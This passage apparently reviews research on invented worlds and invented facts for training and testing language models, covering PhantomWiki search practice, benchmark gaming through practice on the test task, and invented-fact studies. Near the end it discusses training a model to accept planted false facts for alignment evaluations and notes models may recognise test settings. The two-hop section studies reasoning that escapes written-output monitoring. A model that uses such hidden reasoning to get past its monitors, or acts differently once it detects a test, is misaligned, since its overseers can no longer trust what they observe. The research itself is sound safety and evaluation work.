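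The control also does not account for other habits that raise F1, such as answering in as few words as possible. Rewarding correct answers could teach a model to be brief, while rewarding the tags alone would not.

### Copying worked solutions

The researchers also tried supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions. They did this only with the arithmetic problems, because the generator for those problems supplies the solutions.

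| Model and test | Before | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, new arithmetic problems (% correct) | 2 | 77 | 65 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA (F1) | 36 | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, new arithmetic problems (% correct) | 14 | 77 | 85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 59 | 58 | 67 |

Training on worked solutions taught models the arithmetic but helped them little or not at all on HotpotQA. The paper concludes that supervised training failed to teach the general skill, but the evidence supports only a narrower claim. The solutions are strings of definitions such as "r = 2" and "p = r", and a model that imitates them may learn a style that doesn't suit questions about articles. Worked solutions to PhantomWiki questions might transfer better, but the experiment didn't include any.

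Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on the generator's own problems by about 62 points and its score on HotpotQA by 12. The two measures differ, but a tester who saw only the first would greatly overestimate how much the model had improved at reading real text.

### Learning to search an invented world

A model that is given every article doesn't have to search for the relevant ones. *PhantomEnvironments*, from September 2026, makes the model find articles with a search tool instead. The training world has 1,000 people, and the questions chain up to seven family relations and friendships. The model starts with only the question, writes a search query, and receives three articles. It can repeat this for up to ten turns before it answers.

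Four small models each trained for one pass over about 55,000 questions, then searched real documents from five benchmarks and invented documents from the invented half of SynthWorlds. The table gives F1 scores before and after training for five of these six tests. The last column is the knowledge advantage gap, the difference between the two SynthWorlds scores.

| Model | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | FRAMES | SynthWorlds, real names | SynthWorlds, invented names | Gap |
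|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 → 60.9 | 21.9 → 39.4 | 12.6 → 27.4 | 17.7 → 34.6 | 9.9 → 34.2 | 7.8 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 → 64.1 | 24.5 → 44.7 | 16.2 → 35.4 | 23.6 → 39.1 | 15.6 → 40.6 | 8.0 → −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8 → 55.8 | 9.4 → 35.9 | 6.8 → 23.4 | 8.6 → 30.8 | 3.8 → 27.0 | 4.8 → 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 36.1 → 47.6 | 17.9 → 27.2 | 14.1 → 21.6 | 17.3 → 26.7 | 10.3 → 18.3 | 7.0 → 8.4 |

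Every score rose, most by far more than chance could explain. The training articles were made up of stock sentences, so the models did not need practice at searching natural prose to get better at it.

The paper reports no control for formatting, so it is less clear how much of the gain comes from search skill. An agent has to put its queries in one pair of tags and its answer in another. Llama-3.2-3B started with a very low score, and some of its improvement may come from learning to use the tool at all.

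The Qwen models also learned to search more when a question had more steps, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Llama did so up to a point, and Phi-4-mini did not. When the researchers pooled the documents of all six tests into one collection, which contained many near-duplicates, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from 48.4 to 46.5 and Llama's from 35.1 to 29.9.

### Invented practice against real practice

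The researchers then trained the same models on 55,000 real questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, letting them search Wikipedia articles from 2018. On the three benchmarks that draw on the same articles, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 F1 after training on the real questions and 52.2 after training in the invented world.

According to *PhantomEnvironments*, the order reverses on newer material. Results by benchmark, from one training run of each kind, show where the reversal comes from:

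| Test | Qwen2.5-3B, invented practice | Qwen2.5-3B, real practice | Qwen2.5-7B, invented practice | Qwen2.5-7B, real practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.5 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 74.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 56.0 | 62.5 | 65.0 | 71.0 |
| MuSiQue | 41.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 | 51.6 |
| SynthWorlds, real names | 35.9 | 37.6 | 40.3 | 43.2 |
| SynthWorlds, invented names | 34.8 | 25.1 | 41.8 | 33.8 |
| FRAMES | 27.6 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 30.7 |

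Training on real data worked slightly better even on the real-named half of SynthWorlds, which comes from a 2025 database. Training on invented data worked clearly better on invented names, where the models could not rely on memory, and on FRAMES, the only test of real facts where it had the advantage.

FRAMES differs from the real training questions in number of steps as well as date. Its questions need between 2 and 15 steps, while most Natural Questions items need a single fact and HotpotQA questions take two steps. The invented world had chains of up to seven relations, so practice with longer chains could explain the result without any role for fictional facts. FRAMES is also new only compared with the 2018 articles. It uses Wikipedia as of June 2023, and Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so the models had probably already seen much of that material.

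Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini also did better on the newer tests when trained on real data than when trained on invented data. This was true even though a couple of their real-data training runs became unstable, often about halfway through, and the researchers had to use an earlier checkpoint.

A fairer comparison would match the two training sets for the number of steps. Training data from an invented world costs almost nothing to produce, and the results so far suggest that it gives small models most of the improvement they get from real data. It may work better than real data when the facts are unfamiliar.

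### Whether the knowledge gap closes

In the full results, only the two Qwen models support the claim in the paper's introduction that training in the invented world closes the knowledge advantage gap. Llama's gap fell from 4.8 to 3.8 points, and Phi-4-mini's grew from 7.0 to 8.4.

Neither of those two changes means much by itself. If the scores are independent, each change has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The Qwen models' reductions of 7.4 and 9.5 points are about two and a half to three standard errors, so they are probably real.

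Both models also improved with invented names relative to real ones. Before training, Llama's score with invented names was less than half its score with real ones. Afterwards it was 88% of that score. For Phi-4-mini the figure rose from 60% to 69%, even though the gap in points widened, because both of its scores went up.

The gap probably closed because the trained models found more of the documents they needed and had less need for memory. A gap can also close because a model forgets what it knew, but the Qwen models didn't forget. Qwen2.5-3B answered 14.2% of factual recall questions correctly before training and 14.4% afterwards. Phi-4-mini is again the exception, with recall falling by about two points.

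### Extra conditions taught a shortcut

Models that practised on a harder variant of the training questions improved less on real benchmarks than those that practised on plain chains. In the harder variant, half of the questions had two or three extra conditions, as in "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?"

The conditions in the question were enough to identify the answer, just as the job identified the only pilot in the six-person world. An agent that searched for the whole question often got the right article at once, without finding Alice's parent, and it had thousands of chances to learn this shortcut.

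The agent trained on extra conditions still searched for whole questions when it worked with real text. Given a MuSiQue question about which song Paul McCartney wrote for the performer of "Valotte", it searched for the entire question, then for several near-copies of it, and answered "Too Late for Goodbyes", a song by Julian Lennon. The agent trained on plain chains first searched for the performer of "Valotte", learned that it was Lennon, and then found "Hey Jude". Real questions rarely contain a detail unusual enough for searching the whole question to work.

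In a third variant, half of the questions compared two people, for example by age. Training on these questions helped mainly with comparison questions in the real benchmarks. Models therefore improve most on the types of question the generator produces, and they also learn any flaws in those questions.

### Invented web pages

*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a richer practice world. A program generates fictional people, companies, cities and countries, and a language model writes a web page about each. Producing the 3,600 pages and 41,000 questions cost $50. Agents first see short search results and then choose which pages to open, as people do on the web.

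The researchers also removed links that an agent could not reliably discover by searching. For each link between two pages, they generated 15 plausible queries and kept the link only if at least 5 of them found the target page. Without this filter, an agent that reasoned soundly could miss a reward because the search tool had failed.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 58.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks. ASearcher, an agent built on the same model, averaged 56.6% when trained on local documents and 54.6% when trained on the live web. On GAIA, a set of 103 difficult research tasks that require the live web, the new agent solved 42.7% within four attempts and the web-trained ASearcher solved 38.8%, a difference of four tasks. The new agent's lead over the web-trained ASearcher was more convincing on xbench-DeepSearch, another set of research tasks, at 49% against 32%, although the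 locally trained ASearcher scored 43%.

According to an appendix, the agents also trained for 200 steps on real questions with real Wikipedia articles, to get used to such documents. This weakens the evidence that skills learned in invented worlds carry over to real text. Zhang and colleagues tested their method without several of its other parts, but not without this one. The benefit also depended on the starting model. After the same training, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.5%, 12 points below the base version.

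### What transfer leaves open

All of these models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Strong models may already have the skills that small ones gain from such practice. Most of the tests on real text used questions about Wikipedia, whose articles each have one subject and a clear title, much like PhantomWiki's. None of these studies tested the trained models on a company's emails or on legal files.

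Two tests can also share a skill without having comparable scores. In these experiments, a single model's scores on two tests rise together during training. This doesn't establish that a model that scores higher than another in PhantomWiki will also score higher on real text, or that 60 points means the same on both tests.

Familiarity with the task may also explain part of the transfer. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with versions that other teams had trained to reason about mathematics. The trained versions scored 27 percentage points higher on average. The researchers then gave every model, including the original, brief practice on the benchmark, guided only by one worked answer and the model's own majority votes. The average lead almost disappeared, although one group of models,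 which had learned from a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

The same could be true of PhantomWiki practice, which gets a model used to reading several passages, following a chain of facts and giving a short answer. A researcher could test this by giving the untrained model similar brief practice on HotpotQA and checking whether the PhantomWiki-trained model still did better. Neither PhantomWiki study reports this comparison.

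### When the generator becomes a training ground

If training on invented worlds makes models better at handling real text, developers have a good reason to do it, but this makes the worlds less useful as tests. A public generator can produce unlimited practice questions, and every world it generates has the same sentence patterns and question types.

*PhantomEnvironments* provides direct evidence that the effect of practice carries over to new worlds. The trained agents did as well in an unfamiliar world of 1,000 people as in the one they had trained on, and only slightly worse in a world of 10,000. The researchers rightly take this as a sign that the models had not just memorised facts. It also means that a practised model keeps the same advantage when a tester generates a new world from a fresh seed.

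Training in an invented world can greatly improve a model's scores on questions about that world. Zhang and colleagues set aside 642 of their own questions as a test. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 17.6% of the simpler ones and 3.3% of the complex ones correctly. After training, it reached 75.0% and 40.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, scored 69.4% and 47.6%. These similar scores don't show that the two models are equally good at search, because DeepSeek-V3.2 had not practised in this world. Some of Qwen3-8B's gain may also be memory, because the test and training questions come from the same 3,600 pages.

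Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They distinguish it from contamination and do not regard it as misconduct. A developer may do it without aiming at any particular benchmark. Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, for example, had been trained extensively on synthetic reasoning problems before the PhantomWiki experiments began.

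### Keeping part of the test private

The simplest defence is to keep the generator's seed secret. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering problems, publishes its generator but not the seed for its official test cases, so anyone can check how the cases are made without seeing them. The operators also publish only summary results, since an agent's solution to a case would reveal the answer. These measures protect the answers, but a developer can still practise on cases generated from other seeds.

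A tester can also keep some of the generator's settings private. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which trains agents to find security holes in Linux systems, draws the values for training and held-out tasks from separate pools. An audit found no overlap between them. For PhantomWiki, this would mean private lists of names, jobs and hobbies, and perhaps private sentence templates. Having learned the public wording could then not help a model. It would still have learned the kinds of task, however. In the Linux study's separate fixed benchmark, 10 of the 12 scenarios were of types that the training generator covered.

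Holding back whole types of question is a stronger defence. *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of machine-learning research tasks, separates training tasks from test tasks and asks developers not to optimise for the test set. It also reports performance in subject areas left out of training. Instructions tuned on a wider range of generated tasks worked better even in those areas, which suggests that varied practice can teach more than the form of a test.

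A PhantomWiki tester could write private questions in which two branches meet, which the public grammar never produces, or add relations such as landlord and tenant. The tester would then compare how much a model's score changes on the public and private questions. Suppose a new version of a model rises from 40 to 80 on the public question types but only from 35 to 50 on the private ones. The public gain is 25 points larger, and up to that much of it may come from practice on the public types. The private questions may also be harder to improve on, so the tester should first measure how both scores change in models that have certainly not practised on the public types.

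Keeping a test secret gives limited protection, because outsiders can imitate it from its published examples. *ARC-GEN* (2025) is an open generator that produces new examples for all 400 training tasks of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 and is designed to match the style of the originals. Its makers built it to provide more training examples for models.

### Letting every model practise

The opposite approach is to give all models the same practice before the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, and the rankings from different benchmarks then agreed more closely. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, proves that the approach can also change developers' incentives. In its model of competing developers, ordinary benchmarks lead to no stable outcome, because at least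 one developer can always gain by changing how it trains for the test. With equal practice, and under mild conditions, there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

The main difficulty is usually finding suitable practice material. Wang and Heckel trained one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several mathematics collections, and its score on the same test varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. A generator solves this problem because it can give every model the same 10,000 questions about worlds that will not appear in the test.

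But the tester must be able to train each model, which rules out commercial models whose owners don't permit it. The scores are also less useful to a company that plans to use a model as it comes, because they estimate how good the model could become at the task with training rather than how good it is already.

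## Whether invented facts can stand in for knowledge learned in training

Researchers also train models on invented documents and then ask closed-book questions about them. They know which documents stated a fact, in what words and how often. Nobody knows this about a real fact such as Mozart's date of birth, which appears in the training data of any large model. Invented facts therefore let researchers study how a model learns, combines, updates and forgets facts.

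Results from invented facts apply more widely only if models treat those facts like ones learned in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text. This is uncertain, partly because most invented facts enter a model through *fine-tuning*, a short additional round of training.

### Biographies of people who never lived

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided that problem by pretraining small models from scratch on nothing but the biographies of 100,000 invented people. A program chose each person's date and city of birth, university, field of study and employer at random, and took the city of work from the employer's headquarters. It then wrote six sentences, picking each from about 50 templates. (LongBioBench puts similar biographies in the prompt.)

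The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people, which taught it the question format. They tested it on the other half. Its training data had included these people's biographies but no questions about them.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the test group |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
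| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. Given the preceding text in a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of questions correctly, and much of that accuracy came from birth dates, which always followed directly after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, did no better.

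To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state just after it had read the person's name. The classifier was right about 2% of the time, hardly better than guessing, when the model had been trained on one biography per person, and almost every time when it had been trained on five varied biographies per person. The model trained on single biographies had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question gives only the name.

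If each invented fact inserted into a model appears in only one document, or in many copies of one document, the model may answer wrongly only because the wording was too uniform. Other training text can also affect the answers. Adding varied biographies for some people improved answers about people who had only one, and mixing the practice questions into pretraining raised accuracy with single biographies to 86.6%.

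### What the biographies leave out

Several later studies adopted this kind of data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives three reasons for the choice: the tester controls the data completely, no fact follows from another, and small models trained on such biographies store and use knowledge much as large language models do.

Recall is easy to measure when the facts are independent, but this is unrealistic because most real facts are related to others. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, only the city of work depends on another fact, the employer. The city had the lowest accuracy after fine-tuning, and the models tended to link it to the employer instead of the person.

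The repetition of facts is also unrealistic. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the same series, uses a setting in which the model is trained on every fact 1,000 times. Each biography has six sentences, which can appear in any order, and each sentence has 50 templates. This allows 50⁶ × 6!, or about 11 trillion, biographies per person, so the model is almost never trained on the same one twice. Few real people receive such even and varied coverage. The models have also learned nothing about the real world, so they can't confuse an invented person with a real one.

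### Learning a fact or learning its wording

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) used documents that look more like web pages. GPT-4o invented 100 events and wrote about each in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. The researchers then trained existing open models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text.

They tested memory for wording by giving a model the start of a training document and checking whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. They tested memory for facts with multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had failed to answer without the document. Early in training, the models also got better at predicting unseen documents about the same events. With more repetition, they got worse at this again, while their word-for-word recall kept improving.

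GPT-4o had also produced a structured list of the people, places and other details in each event. Models trained on these lists memorised them quickly but improved least on the questions. This agrees with the biography experiments, but there were far fewer lists than documents, so the models saw each list more often during training. The smaller improvement could therefore be due to the format, the repetition or both.

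The separation between facts and style was also incomplete. When the researchers left a third of the events out of training, Llama-3.1-8B still improved on questions about those events, almost as much as on questions about the events it was trained on. The model may have learned what sort of detail GPT-4o tends to invent, or the stories may have overlapped.

A tester can allow for this by keeping some events out of training and asking about them as a control. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60% on the events in the training data and from 40% to 55% on the held-out events. Then only about 5 points of the 20-point gain reflect knowledge of particular events.

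### Two hundred mentions or one

*ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) compares invented facts directly with real ones. Half of the benchmark describes Geminon, fictional creatures modelled on Pokémon, and the other half consists of news articles published after the tested models were trained. In both halves, the main questions concern facts that appear in about 200 records or more. The benchmark is designed to test *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a program releases. A model learns from the records under this limit and writes imitations of them, then a second copy of the original model trains on the imitations.

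These are the percentages of correct answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. A lower ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

| Training data | Invented creatures | Real news |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Original records | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Imitations without privacy protection | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Imitations with ε = 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Imitations with ε = 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

The conditions rank in nearly the same order for both kinds of fact, and the relative loss is similar. With ε = 100, the model kept about 14% of the improvement from unprotected imitations on the creatures and about 13% on the news. A researcher who tested only on the invented creatures would have judged this privacy method correctly.

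The same researcher would have overestimated by 26 points how well the model learns from the original records, even though the news questions were marked more leniently. A language model accepted paraphrases for those questions, while answers about creatures had to match exactly. News articles are messier and sometimes contradict each other.

Repetition made a large difference. Training on the original records raised the model's accuracy from 0.9% to 5.0% on questions about facts about creatures that appeared in only one record. A corpus that states each fact once may therefore suit tests of search, but it is a poor way to give a model new knowledge.

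### Combining two facts without writing anything down

A model may have learned two facts and still fail to combine them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* with questions that the model had to answer without written reasoning. They wanted to know whether models can reason in ways that people would miss by monitoring only what the models write.

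Real facts are a poor test of whether a model can combine facts it learned separately. A model that correctly names the spouse of the singer of "Imagine" may have identified John Lennon and then recalled Yoko Ono, or it may have read about "Imagine" and Ono in the same article. If the two facts are invented and appear only in separate training documents, the model can't have seen the song and the spouse together.

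The researchers invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and phrased each question in 30 ways. For 450 pairs, the training data also contained the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") with its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the individual facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out their reasoning, but scored no better than chance when they could not.

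The models did better when the two facts were in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded when only the first fact was invented. In this version, Llama 3 8B learned facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and was asked questions about the language, such as who created it. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If recall of one fact was independent of recall of the other, it could recall both for about 64% of the questions. It answered about 20% correctly, so it combined the facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could recall both.

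The second experiment shows that these models can combine separately learned facts without writing, though a tester who had run only the first experiment might have concluded otherwise.

### Why two invented facts fail

Two results are evidence against blaming the failure on fine-tuning, which may store facts differently from pretraining. First, the model could use the invented facts about Nadia, which it also learned through fine-tuning. Second, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) added a friend and an enemy to each of 100,000 invented biographies and pretrained small models on them from scratch. The models recalled up to 97% of single facts but scored about 1% on questions such as when someone's friend was born.

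The layers in which a model stores the facts could also matter. A model processes text one layer at a time, so it must find Hay in an earlier layer than the one that holds Hay's birthplace. If the order were random, the model should still answer about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues forced the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, and the model still failed.

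They suspect instead that the model represents Hay in two incompatible ways. It learns Hay as an output, a word to produce, when it learns whom Russ married, but as an input, a word it has just read, when it learns where Hay was born. A model that writes "Hay" before answering turns the output into an input. A model that answers immediately must use the output form to look up Hay's birthplace, which training never required.

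Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in a small model trained from scratch on symbols. The training data included every individual fact but combined only some of them. The model could later use a fact that had not been combined in training as the first step, but never as the second. Its lower layers identified the linking entity correctly, but its upper layers had not learned to look anything up from that internal representation. When the researchers made the upper and lower halves of the model share the same parameters, it could combine all the facts.

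This could explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. Scala's creator had probably appeared in pretraining texts that required the model to link facts about Scala, whereas Hay's birthplace appeared only in isolation. If so, the model should fail when the order is reversed. After learning an invented mascot for Scala, it would not be able to name the mascot of the language that Martin Odersky created. Balesni and colleagues didn't test this order.

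Practice in combining facts also helped in the experiment by Karmim and colleagues, but only for the people it covered. Training a GPT-2 model on text that connected people's facts without naming the friend raised its accuracy on new questions about those people to 54% with ordinary sentences and 71% with structured data. Text that named the friend did not help on its own, but a mixture of all these kinds of text gave the best result, 76%. Accuracy stayed at 1–2% for people who never appeared in such text. Their friends didn't appear in it either, so it is unclear from this result which of the two facts needed the practice. Some of the 76% may also reflect recall, since the text had already linked the facts.

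The failure does not seem inevitable for invented facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that models similar to GPT-2 could combine new facts when the training data presented single facts differently, with no extra examples of combining them. The new format put facts in the position where the second step happens. This worked only if it gave practised and unpractised facts a shared representation.

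### Real facts can fail as well

The comparison with real facts also depends on which facts the tester chooses. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 questions about real facts. They searched 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same one. They also found that 85% of the questions in an earlier set were open to shortcuts.

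A test of 41 models counted only questions for which a model knew both facts. The best models answered more than 80% correctly without written reasoning when the linking entity was a country, as in "the national anthem of the country where this university is". They answered only about 6% correctly when it was a year, as in "the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in this person's birth year".

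Only 166 of the 7,232 questions use a country, while 6,975 use a year. A model that scored 80% on the country questions and 6% on the year questions would average about 8% over both, so a single score for "real facts" would mostly reflect how models handle years. The scores come from 2024 models, and newer ones may do better.

So invented facts do not always understate what models can do with real ones. A score near zero for two invented facts is far below the result for countries but close to the result for years. Countries have an advantage because training text often uses them as the starting point for other facts. It doesn't use an invented person such as Hay, or most real people, in this way.

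Two newer studies confirm that combining real facts can be difficult. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) first checked that models reliably knew the dates of real events, then asked questions that required two dates. Qwen3-8B got all 17 right, while DeepHermes-3 got 9 of 19 wrong, although the two models knew single facts about equally well. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. *Physics of Language Models* (November 2026) pretrained a range of models on real public text. Without written reasoning, only models with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% on a question about birth years, which the paper calls arguably the simplest two-step question. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

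The difficulty extends beyond simple facts. According to *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds*, models fine-tuned on observations from an invented world learned its individual causes and effects but did poorly at combining them into new causal chains.

### Events that have not happened yet

Developers also need to add new facts to finished models, and to test this they need facts that the models don't already know. Recent real changes, such as a new prime minister, work only until the next models learn them in pretraining. Many benchmarks therefore use false facts, for example that the United Kingdom is part of Oceania.

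In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that such facts contradict too many other facts. If the United Kingdom is in Oceania, it is unclear whether England can win the European football championship. The United Kingdom and Europe appear together in 120,340 Wikipedia articles. In one popular set of false facts, 38% of the edited pairs appear together in at least 1,000 articles.

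The ParallelEvents benchmark describes 41 fictional events between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup, a British election and several natural disasters. A typhoon in 2032, for example, contradicts nothing a model has learned, but it can still strike a real country and have plausible consequences.

Building the set took about 350 hours of human labour. The researchers discarded and regenerated more than a quarter of the events and edited 35% of the entities by hand, often to fix duplicate names, impossible dates or broken tournament brackets. They can move all the dates forward as 2030 approaches.

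In the experiments, they inserted between 20 and 1,536 facts. These are the percentages of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B with 542 new facts:

| Method | Single facts | Several facts combined | Consequences of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts in the prompt | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 |
| Training on articles and worked answers | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 |
| Both | 98.5 | 54.8 | 76.9 |

Training alone was worse for single facts, mainly because the model got exact numbers such as wind speeds wrong. It was no better for combining facts, even though the trained model could write out its reasoning. It did much better on consequences, partly because the trained model refused less often. Models given the facts in the prompt declined to answer 44% of those questions, while the training discouraged unnecessary refusals. The consequences also don't follow logically from the list of facts, so this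 part of the answer key depends on human judgement.

Training on the new facts made the model lose some old ones. After training on the invented events alone, Llama's score on PopQA, a test of real facts, fell from 33.0% to 26.8%. Adding general training data brought it back up to 31.1%. An experiment with invented facts can therefore reveal a real side effect, provided that it also tests the model on real facts.

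### Forgetting authors who never existed

*Unlearning* means removing particular knowledge from a model while keeping the rest, for instance after someone asks a company to delete their personal data. TOFU, released in 2024, tests this with 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions and answers about each. A tester fine-tunes a model on all the authors, applies an unlearning method to some of them, and compares the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. If the method works, the two models should behave alike.

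Such a comparison is rarely possible for real knowledge, because it would require pretraining the model again without those facts. But success on TOFU may be weak evidence that a method can remove something a model learned in pretraining. The model learns TOFU's facts in a short final round of training, which an unlearning method may just undo. By contrast, a model learns about Mozart from thousands of documents spread throughout pretraining, and many other facts depend on what it learns.

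Other details of TOFU strengthen this criticism. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that it provides only questions and answers, not documents about its invented authors, and Liu and colleagues note that it doesn't repeat facts across many records. The biography experiments showed that varying how a fact is presented changes where a model stores it, so it could also change how hard the fact is to remove.

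Some evidence, however, suggests that invented facts behave like real ones in at least one respect. Balesni and colleagues cite earlier studies of the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A is B" cannot answer questions that start from B. These studies found it in models that learned real facts in pretraining, invented facts in pretraining and invented facts in fine-tuning.

A more direct test would include facts about some invented authors in pretraining, spread across many varied documents, and add facts about others by fine-tuning at the end. The tester would check that the model recalls both groups equally well, then apply the same unlearning method to each. If the method removed both sets of facts equally well, TOFU would be a reasonable substitute for the harder task of removing facts learned in pretraining.

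### Where the substitution holds

| What the tester wants to study | How well invented facts represent it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether varied wording helps a model use what it has read | Well; stock biographies and web-style documents agree | Allen-Zhu and Li; Kirchenbauer and colleagues |
| Which training data passes on more knowledge | Well for the relative loss under privacy protection | ContinuousBench, by Liu and colleagues |
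| How much a model learns from real text | Badly; invented creatures gave a score 26 points too high | ContinuousBench, by Liu and colleagues |
| Whether a model can use a fact in both directions | Well; the reversal curse affects real and invented facts | Studies cited by Balesni and colleagues |
| Combining two facts without written reasoning | Badly if both are invented; better if the second is real | Balesni and colleagues; SOCRATES, by Yang and colleagues |
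| Adding new facts to a model | Probably well with future events, badly with false facts | Zheng and colleagues |
| Removing facts learned in pretraining | Doubtful; TOFU removes only recently fine-tuned facts | The design of TOFU; no direct comparison |

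## Whether models take invented documents at face value

Results from invented documents apply to real ones only if the model treats both alike. If a tester writes the files of a fictional company, the model may reject a single statement in them, such as a report that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. It may find a statement plausible but distrust the unsigned memo that contains it. Or it may conclude that the company doesn't exist and that the files are part of a test, which matters most when they are the setting for a test of behaviour.

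### Getting a model to accept a false statement

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a model to accept any false fact that a tester puts in its prompt. They wanted a tool for alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

In the existing method, researchers train a separate model for each false fact, here on 10,000 invented documents. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on about 1,000 facts. For each fact, language models wrote about 500 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. A tag before each document stated the fact in one sentence. To test the model, the researchers put a new fact in the tag and asked questions about it, normally without any documents in the prompt.

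A response counted as showing belief if it treated the fact as true and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in the model's reasoning. A response that used a phrase like "The provided facts say" failed. A reading test is less strict, since a model that answers "According to her article, Cora is a surveyor" has understood the article.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B followed the false fact in 30% of its responses before training, but in only 8% without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger report that belief in new facts, measured with simple questions, rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. An appendix gives about 54% for 100 facts, excluding answers that cite the prompt, so the higher figures may include such answers. Adding documents about each fact raised belief less than adding facts did. With 40 training facts, going from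 100 to 500 documents per fact raised it only from 28% to 32%.

The belief was not very firm. When a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted the false fact, the trained model kept asserting it in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the untrained model. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed about 90% of new facts after training, but it followed them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

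A model may also respond as if a statement were true while representing it internally as false. To check for this, the researchers translated the model's internal state into its ten most closely related words and counted those like "false" and "wrong". Just after reading a false fact, the untrained model averaged 0.53 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The trained model averaged 0.013 for false facts and 0.010 for true ones. Training also lowered the count for false statements outside the tag, so it may have made the model less sensitive to falsehood in general.

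Untrained models don't always resist false statements. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. It fell less on questions where the model also knew related facts. When a test document alters real facts, the score therefore depends partly on how much else the model knows about the subject, and not only on how well it reads.

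### Facts about things the model has never met

A model has no stored facts about an invented person that could contradict the document. The closest comparison in the study by Sutradhar and Roger uses facts dated after the model's training, such as the discovery of a new fundamental force in March 2026. These facts had low belief rates. On every evaluation, the model trained on many facts showed less belief in them than models trained on one fact each. The researchers explain that the model attributed the fact to the prompt because it knew nothing about the events.

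That is the right response in a reading test. A model that attributes a fact to the document hasn't rejected the fact. But when a statement such as "light travels slower than sound" contradicts what the model learned well in training, the model may answer from that instead of the document and get the question wrong.

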